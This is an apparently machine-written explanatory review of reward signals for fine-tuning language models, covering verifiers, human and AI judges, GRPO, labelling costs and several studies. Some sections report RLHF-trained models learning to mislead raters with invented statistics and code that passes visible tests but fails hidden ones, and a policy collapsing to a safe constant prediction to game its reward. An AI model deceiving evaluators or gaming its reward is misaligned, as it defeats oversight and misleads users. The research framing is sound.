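# Choosing a reward signal for language model fine-tuning when expert judgement is too costly

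## What a reward signal is and why expert judgement runs short

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further to do a particular job well, such as answering questions or explaining a medical result. If they have finished examples of the job, they can train the model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model instead makes its own attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

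Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, break the procedure into a loop of generation, assessment and training. During generation, the policy (the model being trained) receives a prompt and samples several outputs, which differ because it chooses each token partly at random. During assessment, a person, a program or another model assigns each output a number, which is the reward signal. During training, an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The loop then repeats with the updated policy.

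The reward is usually a single number for the whole output. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats the entire response as one action with one reward. So an explanation with three sound steps and one false one gets one score, and the algorithm makes all four steps more likely or all four less likely. The policy gets no other information about how good its attempt was, so if the score rises with length, the policy learns to write longer responses, whether or not the developer wanted them.

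### Who or what supplies the score

In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the output by checking it against a known answer or a test. For example, it may check whether the output exactly matches the answer to a mathematics problem, or whether a piece of code passes a set of tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the name. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, points out that developers using RLVR don't have to collect preferences or train a model to predict them. However, they must already have the answer or test.

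In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge outputs by comparing or rating them. People cannot keep pace with a policy that produces thousands of outputs an hour, so developers normally collect a fixed set of judgements and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how those people would judge a new output. The reward model then scores the policy's outputs during training.

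Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces human judges with another language model, called an AI judge. In the original form, the AI judge's preferences are used to train a reward model, just as human preferences would be. Besta and colleagues also list a direct form, in which the judge scores the policy's outputs during training and there is no reward model. A developer who wants specialist judgement can prompt the AI judge to assess the output as a dietitian or psychologist, for example, making it a role-played expert judge.

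Besta and colleagues rightly distinguish both forms of RLAIF from RLVR. A verifier's score is based on a fact that anyone can check, whereas an AI judge's score is based on an opinion. The two are interchangeable in the training code because both take text and return a number.

### From comparisons to a number

Most human feedback arrives as comparisons, because people find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from a public dataset. Somebody asked two models who the president of South Africa was. One answered Jacob Zuma. The other answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer. The record contains the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, but no score for either response.

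The Bradley-Terry model gets scores out of such records. It supposes that every output has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring output A to output B depends on the two scores like this:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. To fit a reward model, developers adjust its parameters so that it assigns high probability to the choices people made. The loss for each comparison is −log P(winner preferred to loser). This is about 0.13 if the model scores the winner two points higher and about 2.13 if it scores the loser two points higher, so confident mistakes have the most influence on how the parameters change.

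Only the difference d appears in the formula, so adding ten points to every score changes no probability. Liu and colleagues conclude that comparisons can never reveal the absolute level of a score, which means a reward of 4 has no meaning by itself. Lambert warns that the winning response is often not correct, only better than the alternative shown. When a non-specialist compares two wrong explanations, the recorded preference looks the same as any other.

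### What the training algorithm does with the scores

Differences matter again at the next stage. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which many later projects adopted. The older standard method trains an extra model, often as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that model. It samples a group of G outputs for the same prompt, scores them all, and uses the group's average as the yardstick:

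advantage of output i = r(i) − mean(r(1), …, r(G))

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely. The original version of the algorithm also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives nearly unanimous groups the largest effect on the policy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, gives the example of eight outputs, seven scored 1 for right and one scored 0 for wrong. The wrong output has a raw advantage of −0.875, which becomes −2.65 after division by the standard deviation of 0.33. In a group that splits four to four, each output ends up at plus or minus 1. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) named this effect a difficulty bias, and its variant of the algorithm, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division. Lambert has a reservation about this change,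 because when one attempt in eight succeeds at a hard problem, that success may be the most valuable example in the batch, and leaving out the division reduces its effect.

The choice of formula seems to matter little, judging by the one direct comparison in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), which trained a one-billion-parameter model on school mathematics for 80 steps. Dr. GRPO, which also changes how the loss treats length, beat the standard version in accuracy by 0.003 in one run and 0.018 in the other, about as much as the two runs differed from each other. This is thin evidence, but nothing in it suggests that the choice of formula could make up for a poor reward signal.

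Most recipes also include a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The policy then maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two models' probabilities for the same text differ. It is zero when the models agree and grows as the policy gives more probability to outputs that the starting model would almost never produce. The number β sets how strongly the policy is pulled back towards the starting model. Liu and colleagues explain that this pull is used because a reward model is imperfect, and a policy that moves far enough from the starting model will produce text that the reward model overrates. Past some point, the reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls, which is called over-optimisation.

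The weight given to the penalty, β, varies widely. Shao and colleagues set it at 0.04, while Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, set it at 0.0001. Dr. GRPO drops the penalty, according to another survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). An accurate reward signal matters more when the penalty is weaker.

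### Which errors cancel and which do not

Because GRPO uses only the differences between scores within a group, some errors in the reward signal are harmless. As an example, suppose four explanations answer the same prompt and have invented scores out of ten. A and B have a hesitant tone, while C and D have a confident one. The advantage, not divided by the standard deviation, is in brackets.

| Explanation | Expert | Judge that adds 2 to everything | Judge that adds 3 for a confident tone |
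|---|---|---|---|
| A (hesitant) | 6 (+1.5) | 8 (+1.5) | 6 (0) |
| B (hesitant) | 5 (+0.5) | 7 (+0.5) | 5 (−1) |
| C (confident) | 4 (−0.5) | 6 (−0.5) | 7 (+1) |
| D (confident) | 3 (−1.5) | 5 (−1.5) | 6 (0) |
| Group mean | 4.5 | 6.5 | 6 |

The generous judge is wrong about every single score, and it makes no difference. Its two extra points raise the mean by two as well, so they vanish in the subtraction, and the policy gets the same instruction as it would from the expert. The same holds for a judge that is harsh on a whole topic, since every output in a group answers the same prompt. (There is a limit. A judge so generous that A and B both hit ten out of ten has erased the difference between them.)

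When the judge favours a confident tone, training reinforces C, which the expert ranks third, and suppresses B, which is better than C. A, the best of the four, gets no reinforcement. The judge's scores correlate negatively with the expert's, at about −0.3. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales the advantages but doesn't reorder them. The bonus for confidence stops affecting the advantages once every output in the group has a confident tone, but by then the policy has learnt that tone.

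Random error does less harm than consistent bias. If a tired rater overrates A in one group and D in the next, the mistakes tend to cancel over thousands of groups, whereas a bonus for tone pushes scores the same way every time. This difference matters when choosing between human and AI raters, because Lambert offers the rule of thumb, which may not always hold, that human judgements are noisier but less biased than AI judgements.

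### Four things one may want from an explanation

So far we have used "quality" to mean a single thing, but for explanations it covers at least four. For example, a model might read a patient's blood tests, advise a family doctor whether to refer the patient to a specialist, and add a paragraph of reasons.

One may want the advice to be correct, which later tests can settle. One may also want the paragraph to be plausible (a reader finds its reasons convincing), faithful (its reasons are the ones that produced the advice) and useful (the doctor decides better with it than without it). If the model relied on the patient's age but the paragraph cites falling iron levels, the advice may be correct and the paragraph plausible, but the doctor still has a false picture of how the model works. A faithful paragraph that lists forty laboratory values may not help anybody, and a persuasive paragraph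 supporting wrong advice leaves the doctor worse off than no response would.

| Signal | Correct answer | Plausibility | Faithfulness | Usefulness for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR on the answer | Yes, if there is a known answer | No | No | No |
| RLHF with non-experts | Only where they can check it | Yes, to people like them | No | Only if someone records their decisions |
| RLHF with experts | Often | Yes, to experts | No | Only if someone records users' decisions |
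| RLAIF | As far as the judge's knowledge reaches | To the judge, as a guess about people | No | As a guess |

A verifier that checks only the answer doesn't score the reasoning behind it. It does indirectly encourage sound reasoning to some extent, because sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does. But a model that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning still gets the full reward. Lambert notes that reward models trained to predict whether an answer is correct have the same gap, because their training signal doesn't cover errors in reasoning.

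Raters can only report how a text strikes them. Expert ratings are much more useful than lay ratings because what seems plausible to an expert is more likely to be correct. For example, a specialist will notice that the iron levels in a paragraph could not cause the symptom it mentions, while a lay reader will mostly notice that the paragraph is well written.

Every entry in the faithfulness column is "No", and better raters would not change that, because nobody can tell from a paragraph alone what went on in the model that wrote it. Finding out requires an intervention, such as replacing the written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Zhu and colleagues ran a check of this kind by swapping the reasoning of two models, but they used it as a test after training, not as a reward. It tests whether the text influences the answer, which is only part of faithfulness.

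Researchers can observe how useful an explanation is by giving readers a decision to make and seeing how well they do, but not by asking them which explanation they like.

### What it would cost to have experts score everything

The gamble study by Zhu and colleagues, in which a model learns to explain how people choose between risky options, gives realistic figures for a small run. It used 13,102 training problems, sampled 12 outputs for each, and went through the set three times. A program did the scoring. Suppose experts had done it:

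13,102 problems × 12 outputs × 3 passes = 471,672 outputs

471,672 outputs × 2 minutes = 943,344 minutes, or about 15,700 hours

At 40 hours a week and 48 weeks a year, that is a little over eight years of one person's work. The two minutes per output are assumed, since no study measured them. The same researchers provide a rough check. They asked 20 volunteers, most of them graduate students, to compare ten pairs of explanations each in a session of up to 30 minutes, which allows at most a minute and a half per output. At that speed, the total would be about 11,800 hours. Even at thirty seconds per output, which is hardly enough to read several hundred words and think about them, the total would be 3,900 hours.

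Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a single human preference costs about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, while an AI judgement costs less than one cent. At one judgement each, 470,000 outputs would cost at least $470,000 to judge with human annotators and less than $5,000 with an AI judge. These human prices are for annotators in general, and specialists will presumably charge more.

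Expert scoring also delays training, and hiring more experts shortens the delay without reducing the total cost. Experts cannot score the outputs ahead of time because the policy produces them during training. With 12 outputs per problem, experts must do 24 minutes of work before the policy can learn from one problem. If the developer changes a setting and starts again, the new run produces new outputs that need new scores. Expert scoring is infeasible for larger runs. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 outputs per question and had about 144,000 questions, so one full pass would produce 9.2 million outputs, which would take 307,000 hours to score at two minutes each.

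A reward model greatly reduces the expert time needed, because experts judge only a sample and the model extrapolates from it. OpenAI used 33,000 prompts for this step when training InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for RLHF, according to Lambert. One comparison per prompt, at four minutes each (again assuming two minutes per output), would take 2,200 hours. A large company could pay for that, but a university group probably could not, and it would also have to find the experts. Zhu and colleagues write that RLHF in their own field would need expert annotation on a scale that is not currently available. They mention using stronger language models in the role of expert psychologists as a possible alternative.

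Any substitute for expert judgement has a cost, a scale and a fidelity. Cost is the money and human time needed to obtain the scores, including preparation such as the hours an expert spends writing a rubric (a list of weighted criteria for grading). Scale is the number of outputs the signal can cover during a run without training having to wait for people.

Fidelity is how closely the signal tracks the quality it stands for, such as an expert's considered judgement. It has to be defined relative to a particular quality, because an answer-checking program can have perfect fidelity to correctness and none to plausibility. For GRPO, the signal needs to agree with experts about the differences between outputs to the same prompt. A judge that matches the experts' average score exactly may still be useless if, for example, it rewards a confident tone. Fidelity can also change during a run as the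 policy gradually stops writing the kind of text the starting model wrote, so a measurement made on the starting model's outputs may not hold later.

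## Human labels and AI labels compared on summaries and dialogue

Survey articles still repeat the claim that AI feedback can match human feedback at a much lower price. Liu and colleagues (2026), for example, make it about tasks such as summaries and dialogue, citing a 2023 experiment reported in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024). Lee and colleagues trained one copy of a small model with labels from people and another with labels from an AI judge, where a label records which of two outputs is better. They then asked people which copy's outputs they preferred. The models are now several generations old, so the exact percentages are out of date, but a good deal of later work relies on the result.

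The idea of AI labels came from Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. People chose a set of written principles, and a language model used them to revise some outputs and label preferences between others. The researchers then trained a reward model on a mixture of human and AI preferences. The final policy did better than one trained with supervised fine-tuning alone. However, Lee and colleagues point out that the researchers did not directly compare human and AI labels, so they left open whether AI labels could replace human ones.

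### How the AI judge produced its labels

Lee and colleagues at Google used three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant, and continuing a conversation as a harmless one. Public datasets already held tens of thousands of human-labelled pairs of outputs for each task, and the researchers had an AI judge label the same pairs. The judge was the large version of Google's PaLM 2, and the policy was the extra-small version.

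The prompt for summaries included the line "You are an expert summary rater." A longer version also defined coherence, accuracy and coverage, much as instructions for human annotators do. The judge first wrote out its reasons. The researchers then added those reasons to the prompt, asked for a "1" or a "2", and recorded the probability the judge gave each. This produced a soft label, such as 0.6 to 0.4, which carries more information than a single choice.

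"Expert" in this prompt means someone skilled at rating summaries, not a member of a profession. Both the short and long versions of the prompt included the word, so the experiment did not test whether it helped. Asking the judge for reasons raised its agreement with the human labels on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5% with the short prompt. Adding worked examples mostly lowered agreement, and with the long prompt, eight examples reduced it from 77.4% to 69.8%.

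The order of the two summaries also affected the judge's choice. When the researchers swapped them and asked again, the large model chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, which means it preferred a different summary each time. The extra-small model did so in 56% of pairs. To correct for this, Lee and colleagues asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the answers. If a judge gives summary A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when A comes second, the averaged label is 65%. A judge that always gives 90% to whichever summary comes first ends up at 50%, so its bias doesn't train the reward model to favor either summary.

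With the best prompt, the large judge agreed with the human label on 78% of summary pairs, 69% of helpful pairs and 72% of harmless pairs. Lee and colleagues compared the 78% figure with an earlier estimate that human annotators agree with each other on 73% to 77% of summary pairs. That comparison probably favours the judge, because the researchers had kept only pairs on which the human annotator was highly confident, which are presumably easier to label.

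### From labels to trained models

Each task had two reward models, one trained on the human labels and one on the AI labels. The model trained on human labels matched held-out human labels more often on every task: 79% against 74% for summaries, 76% against 68% for helpfulness and 72% against 70% for harmlessness. This is partly because the test labels came from the same pool of annotators as its training labels. Each reward model then scored the outputs of a separate copy of the policy during reinforcement learning.

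Lee and colleagues also tried the direct variant of RLAIF, asking the judge to rate each new output from 1 to 10. The researchers don't take the single most likely digit. They weight every digit by its probability:

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

If the judge assigns a 20% probability to a 6, 50% to a 7 and 30% to an 8, the score is 7.1, so two outputs that would both get a 7 can still receive different rewards. The score is then rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. A reward model trained on outputs of the starting policy becomes less accurate as the policy changes, and a judge with no special training on those outputs avoids this problem. But the developer must run the judge on every output throughout training, and Lee and colleagues used the extra-small model for this to save computing.

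### What people preferred

Human evaluators then ranked outputs from the different models without knowing which model had produced each one. The baseline was the model before reinforcement learning, which for summaries had been fine-tuned to imitate those that Reddit users attached to their own posts. The table shows the share of comparisons that the first-named model won, and a dash marks a figure missing from the paper.

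| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, adjusted for length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels over baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels over baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels over human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |
| Extra-small judge over baseline | 68% | 59% | – | – |
| Direct variant over baseline | 74% | 65% | 66% | – |
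| Direct variant over extra-small judge with reward model | 60% | 56% | – | – |

The parity claim comes from the third row, where neither 50% nor 52% differs significantly from an even split. This rules out a large gap but doesn't prove equality. The whole study had about 2,000 rating instances across its tasks and comparisons, so it could easily have missed a gap of a few points.

Reinforcement learning made summaries more than a fifth longer, and people tend to prefer longer summaries. Lee and colleagues fitted a statistical model of how length affected the choices and used it to predict the results for summaries of equal length, shown in the adjusted columns. This adjustment, which they describe as imperfect, removed more than half of the lead over the baseline for both human and AI labels. On a fourth dataset, which they mention only briefly, neither kind of label produced a meaningful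 improvement once they had corrected for length.

For the harmlessness task, evaluators marked each response as harmful or harmless. The baseline's responses were harmless 64% of the time, compared with 76% for the model trained on human labels and 88% for the model trained on AI labels. However, this measures only harmlessness, so a model that refused every request would presumably score close to 100%.

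A side experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that it is hard to choose a reward signal without training a policy on it. They trained two policies on labels from two versions of the judge's prompt, the first agreeing with people on 76.1% of pairs and the second on 78.0%. Evaluators preferred the second policy's summaries 59% of the time, but its reward model was less accurate on unseen human labels, at 74.2% against 77.9%. Label agreement and reward model accuracy therefore ranked the two prompts in opposite orders. With only two policies this could be a fluke, but the researchers' conclusion seems right that the real test of a reward model is to train a policy with it and ask people about the results.

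### The cost of a label

The paper's cost estimate uses the 2023 price of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and not of the Google model that did the labelling. On average the judge read 830 tokens and wrote 61, twice per pair because of the swap:

2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 = $0.057, or about $0.06

The estimate for human labels uses the price of Google's own annotation service, roughly $0.11 per 50 words. A post with two summaries averaged 304 words, so a human label cost $0.67. The AI label was therefore about eleven times cheaper. At these rates, labelling all 92,000 summary pairs would cost around $5,500 with AI and $62,000 with people.

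The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators and the difference between crowd workers and experts, so it understates how much cheaper AI labels would be than a specialist's. It does not show whether they would be as good.

### Why parity on these tasks does not carry over to expert ones

An evaluator comparing two summaries needs only the original post to check their accuracy. Comparing two explanations of a blood test would also require medical knowledge, and the experiment has no task of that kind. In a closing statement, Lee and colleagues call for extreme caution in medicine, law and employment, where they would treat the judgements of carefully trained human experts as the gold standard.

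Another reason to expect parity to fail in specialist fields is that a judge's mistakes there can be systematic. Its mistakes about summaries are probably scattered, so they largely cancel out, but a judge that has learned something false about iron deficiency will repeat the mistake in every explanation that touches on it. If the policy comes from the same model family, it may well have learned the same falsehood, and training will then reinforce it.

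### Whether the judge has to be stronger than the demonstrations

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, noticed that popular open models had first learnt to imitate answers written by GPT-3.5 and had then received feedback from the stronger GPT-4. The feedback may have improved the models only by making up for mediocre demonstrations, in which case it would be simpler to have GPT-4 write the demonstrations and leave out reinforcement learning.

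The experiment used several open models and the same set of instructions throughout. One version of each model was trained to imitate GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the instructions, then trained on GPT-4's preferences for the other 90%. Another version was trained only to imitate GPT-4's answers to all of them. Preference training used Direct Preference Optimization, which adjusts the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

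Feedback typically raised the win rate by more than ten percentage points over imitating GPT-3.5 alone. But imitating GPT-4 without feedback did as well or better on every model. When GPT-4 supplied both the demonstrations and the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. The scoring should have favoured feedback, since the same AI judge, with the same prompt, supplied the training preferences and decided the final win rates.

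One proposed explanation is that feedback can only choose among the outputs a policy already produces. In a toy problem with 100 possible outputs, the weak model's typical output ranks around the 40th percentile and the strong model's around the 80th. Training on preferences among the weak model's outputs improves it, but it almost never produces anything at the 80th percentile, so there is almost nothing that good to reinforce. Training the weak model to imitate the strong model's outputs moves it to that level directly.

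One result from Lee and colleagues partly answers this objection. In the fourth row of the table above, the judge was an extra-small model, the same size as the policy, and evaluators still preferred the trained policy to the baseline 68% of the time. This shows that a judge need not be larger than the policy, but the objection is about the judge and whoever wrote the demonstrations. Reddit users wrote the demonstrations for summaries, and these were weak enough that evaluators preferred the trained models' summaries about 80% of the time. Better demonstrations might have achieved much of the same gain.

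The helpful-dialogue result for the direct variant is harder to explain as imitation of the judge, because the judge and the starting policy were the same model. Imitating the judge would have meant training the policy on its own answers, which should have changed it little. Yet evaluators preferred the trained version 66% of the time. Apparently the model could recognise a better answer more reliably than it could produce one, so training on its own feedback improved its answers. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (2025) reports the same pattern with a newer open model, Gemma-2-9B, which improved on its own feedback according to three other AI judges. No people scored those outputs, so some of the improvement may be in qualities that AI judges happen to favour.

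General capability may also be the wrong criterion for choosing a judge. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) found that a weak model trained for one task could give more effective preference feedback than GPT-4 given only a prompt.

Both results can be true. Some of the early enthusiasm for AI feedback was due to GPT-4 being better than GPT-3.5, but some of the gain from AI feedback is real. A developer who can get excellent demonstrations should start with those. Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their conclusion to human feedback, because people find comparing answers much easier than writing them. For a language model, comparing may take more compute than writing, since it has to read both answers first. Specialists, like other people, find comparing easier, so an hour of their time is probably more useful when spent on comparisons.

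### Whether parity held in later comparisons

More recent work tends to treat AI labels as useful but biased. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) assume that an AI judge can differ systematically from people, for example by favouring longer answers or answers from models like itself. They warn that adding a few human labels to a large set of AI labels does not generally remove the bias and can even reinforce it. This fits a minor result of Lee and colleagues, who combined human and AI labels for summaries and found no improvement over human labels alone.

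Xia and colleagues used human labels to estimate the AI judge's bias and subtract it. On summaries and short dialogues, their model performed nearly as well as one trained entirely on human labels, but the correction still requires some human labels.

An individual's choices are harder to predict. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) showed buyers pairs of descriptions, gave a language model each buyer's first few choices and asked it to predict the rest. The model was right 61.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and it beat guessing for 79.2% of the buyers. The paper describes this accuracy as good enough for a preliminary check but too low to replace human evaluation. The figure is not directly comparable with the 78% reported by Lee and colleagues, whose judge predicted confident choices about the quality of a summary, on which most readers would agree. The result suggests that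 a judge that reproduces common taste can still be poor at predicting what an individual user wants.

### Lay raters as the substitute

If AI labels are doubtful where expertise is needed, one could ask ordinary people instead. The best-known evidence against doing so comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They chose two tasks with known answers, so that they could check the raters as well as the models. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. Reinforcement learning used three kinds of reward:

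- for questions, a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments;
- also for questions, a reward model trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots;
- for programs, whether the code passed the two easiest tests, a stand-in for the few simple tests that human raters typically write.

The raters were 35 freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students of computing or electronics. They had three minutes for each question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program. They earned more when they were right. For 250 problems, each group judged outputs from the models before and after reinforcement learning. In the table, the error rate is the share of all outputs that raters misjudged, and the last column is the share of wrong outputs that they accepted as correct.

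| Task and reward | Change in approval | Error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings while correctness barely moved. In the first, raters did worse than chance. They used their full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on programs than before, so they weren't trying less hard. The trained models had become better at inventing statistics and quoting selectively, and their wrong arguments no longer contradicted themselves. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test a rater thought of. One passed all the rater's tests but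 only 26.8% of the full set.

The experiment has a serious flaw, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found from the code that the policy received only about the first 482 tokens of each passage during training. They estimated, using GPT-4o, that this made 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward models received none of the passage. Because the policy lacked the information to answer most questions and wasn't penalized for wrong answers, it could improve its reward only by sounding convincing.

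Chandna and colleagues then reran the setting with the general reward model, using the full passages and a newer policy that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original setup. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer policy, accuracy hardly improved, but it also did not fall as the reward rose, so the choice of model must also have played a part in the original result. They did not repeat the human evaluation, retest the other question setting, or rerun the training on programming problems, about a third of which had also been cut short. Wen and colleagues replied that they had left the information out deliberately, because real raters lack the time to check long documents, but their paper does not mention this.

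The experiment is therefore an unreliable guide to ordinary RLHF, and its effect sizes are probably too large. It is more informative about lay raters of specialist explanations, who are in much the same position as the reward models that were not given the passage. They can tell whether an explanation of a blood test is coherent, but they don't have the facts needed to check it. The analogy is loose because a medical model often has the information needed to answer correctly, whereas this policy usually had no access to it.

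Before any reinforcement learning, careful, paid adults given the passage and three minutes misjudged more than 40% of the answers. This finding does not depend on the flawed training. Labels this inaccurate would be a weak signal even if the policy never learnt to exploit them.

Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding only correct answers, with no rater involved. Correctness improved, and raters accepted far fewer wrong outputs than after training on the substitute rewards. But the explanations were generally unconvincing because the reward did not depend on them. Raters on the question task often marked themselves as unsure.

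### What an expert's label is for

"Matching human labels" can mean different things, depending on why a developer wanted the labels. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles annotators may play.

| Role | What a label is | Whom to ask | If the designers disagree with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | A guess at what the designers would have decided | People who judge as the designers do | The designers can overrule it |
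| Evidence | A report about a fact, or about what a community thinks | People who know the fact, or a cross-section of the community | They have a reason to change their minds |
| Authority | A decision about how the system should behave | A random, representative group | The decision still binds them to some degree |

The summary labels that Lee and colleagues used belong mostly in the first row, because the OpenAI researchers who collected them had defined a good summary as one that they themselves judged to be good. An AI judge with a written definition of a good summary suits this role, since it only has to apply the researchers' standard, and any disagreement with them counts as an error.

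A specialist's label on the content of an explanation is usually evidence about a fact. Coyne's example is whether a model has given the correct dose of a medicine. A pharmacist has the knowledge to answer this, and a thousand members of the public without it would be no substitute, however representative they were. Agreement also has to be interpreted differently here, because if an AI judge and a pharmacist disagree about a dose, the pharmacist is probably right but may not be, and a developer would want to look the dose up.

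An AI judge could therefore, in principle, take over the evidence role. It would have to be right about as often as the specialist on the kinds of output the policy produces, and how often AI judges agree with specialists is an empirical question. But on Coyne's account, authority comes from who the annotators are, so an AI judge could predict a representative group's decisions perfectly and still lack the group's standing to make them.

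Most explanations need more than one kind of annotator. A doctor should judge whether iron deficiency could cause a symptom, but patients know more about whether the wording is too blunt for a frightened patient, and a company may reasonably settle the house style itself. Coyne recommends separate labels for separate qualities, with different annotators where necessary, over a single verdict on which response is better. This reduces the expert time needed, because specialists only judge the part that depends on their knowledge. Where a record or a later outcome already provides the answer to that part, the developer can reward agreement with it and does not need the specialist's label.

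## Rewarding only the checkable answer when explaining risky choices

Psychologists already have a public dataset, choices13k, that records the share of online participants who chose each option in more than 13,000 problems involving gambles. In one problem, option A pays $27 for certain, and option B pays $25 with 90% probability and $92 with 10%. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, to reason in words about such a problem and then predict how many people would choose each option. A program compared the prediction with the participants' actual choices, and nobody rated the reasoning during training.

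The researchers kept back 1,462 problems for testing. Each output earned

reward = 1 − |predicted share choosing B − observed share choosing B|

with both shares written as fractions. If the two predicted shares did not add up to 1, or either fell outside the range from 0 to 1, this reward was zero. A separate format bonus gave 0.25 for exactly one prediction in the required layout and another 0.25 if the prediction came after the reasoning.

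In the paper's example, 71.11% of participants chose option B. Different predictions would earn the following:

| Predicted share for B | Reward for the prediction | Total with full format bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 0.9989 | 1.4989 |
| 65% | 0.9389 | 1.4389 |
| 50% | 0.7889 | 1.2889 |
| 29% | 0.5789 | 1.0789 |

The model learned the format within the first few training steps. After that, every output earned the same bonus, so the bonus cancelled out and only the prediction affected training. The bonus made the model write some reasoning first, but did not depend on the content of that reasoning.

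Predicting 50% is safe under this formula because it earns at least 0.5 on any problem, and 50% is also the most common observed share in the dataset. In early runs with standard GRPO, the model worked out the expected value of each option (its average payoff) in the same repetitive way every time, then predicted 50% for every problem. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation solved this, after other reward formulas and a bonus for varied predictions had failed. That division made almost no difference in the small experiment on school mathematics, so its effect evidently depends on the task.

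The recorded choices are also flawed. In some problems one gamble is clearly better than the other, whatever a person's attitude to risk, so nearly everyone should choose it. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* found that choices in these problems were split more evenly than that, and suggests that participants chose partly at random. A model rewarded for matching the share of people who chose each gamble has to predict carelessness as well as preference, and its reasoning may then give a psychological motive for choices that came from inattention.

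### Prediction with and without reasoning

Zhu and colleagues compared the result with two models that learned directly from the observed shares and wrote no reasoning. One was trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to reproduce the answer text. The other was trained with the method used for Centaur, a model that other researchers had built to predict behaviour in psychology experiments. That method computes the loss only on the numbers.

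| Training method | Mean squared error on test problems | Typical error (square root) | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | .0694 | 26.3 points | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | .0144 | 12.0 points | 5 hours on one A100 chip |
| Centaur-style fine-tuning | .0155 | 12.4 points | 5 hours on one A100 chip |
| Reinforcement learning | .0148 | 12.2 points | 80 hours on four H100 chips |

None of the differences between the three trained models was statistically significant, with p values from 0.19 to 0.56. The tests treated the models' errors as coming from separate sets of problems, which made the tests less sensitive than a problem-by-problem comparison, but the gaps are tiny. None of the three is the best available predictor, since an older neural network that takes the payoffs and probabilities as numbers had reached .0113.

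Reinforcement learning therefore did not improve accuracy, despite using 64 times as many chip-hours on faster chips. Its advantage was that it produced reasoning text, so the method is justified only if that text is a good explanation.

### What the reasoning text shows

The researchers split the trained model's reasoning into steps and had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, name the psychological concepts in each. Expected value came up 6,495 times, risk aversion (a preference for safer options) 5,210 times, and loss aversion (the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains) only 1,676 times. Zhu and colleagues suggest that theorists should therefore pay more attention to rational accounts of human choice. That conclusion seems too strong to draw from these counts, because working out expected values is a sensible first step for anyone predicting a choice, whether or not the people choosing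 did the same.

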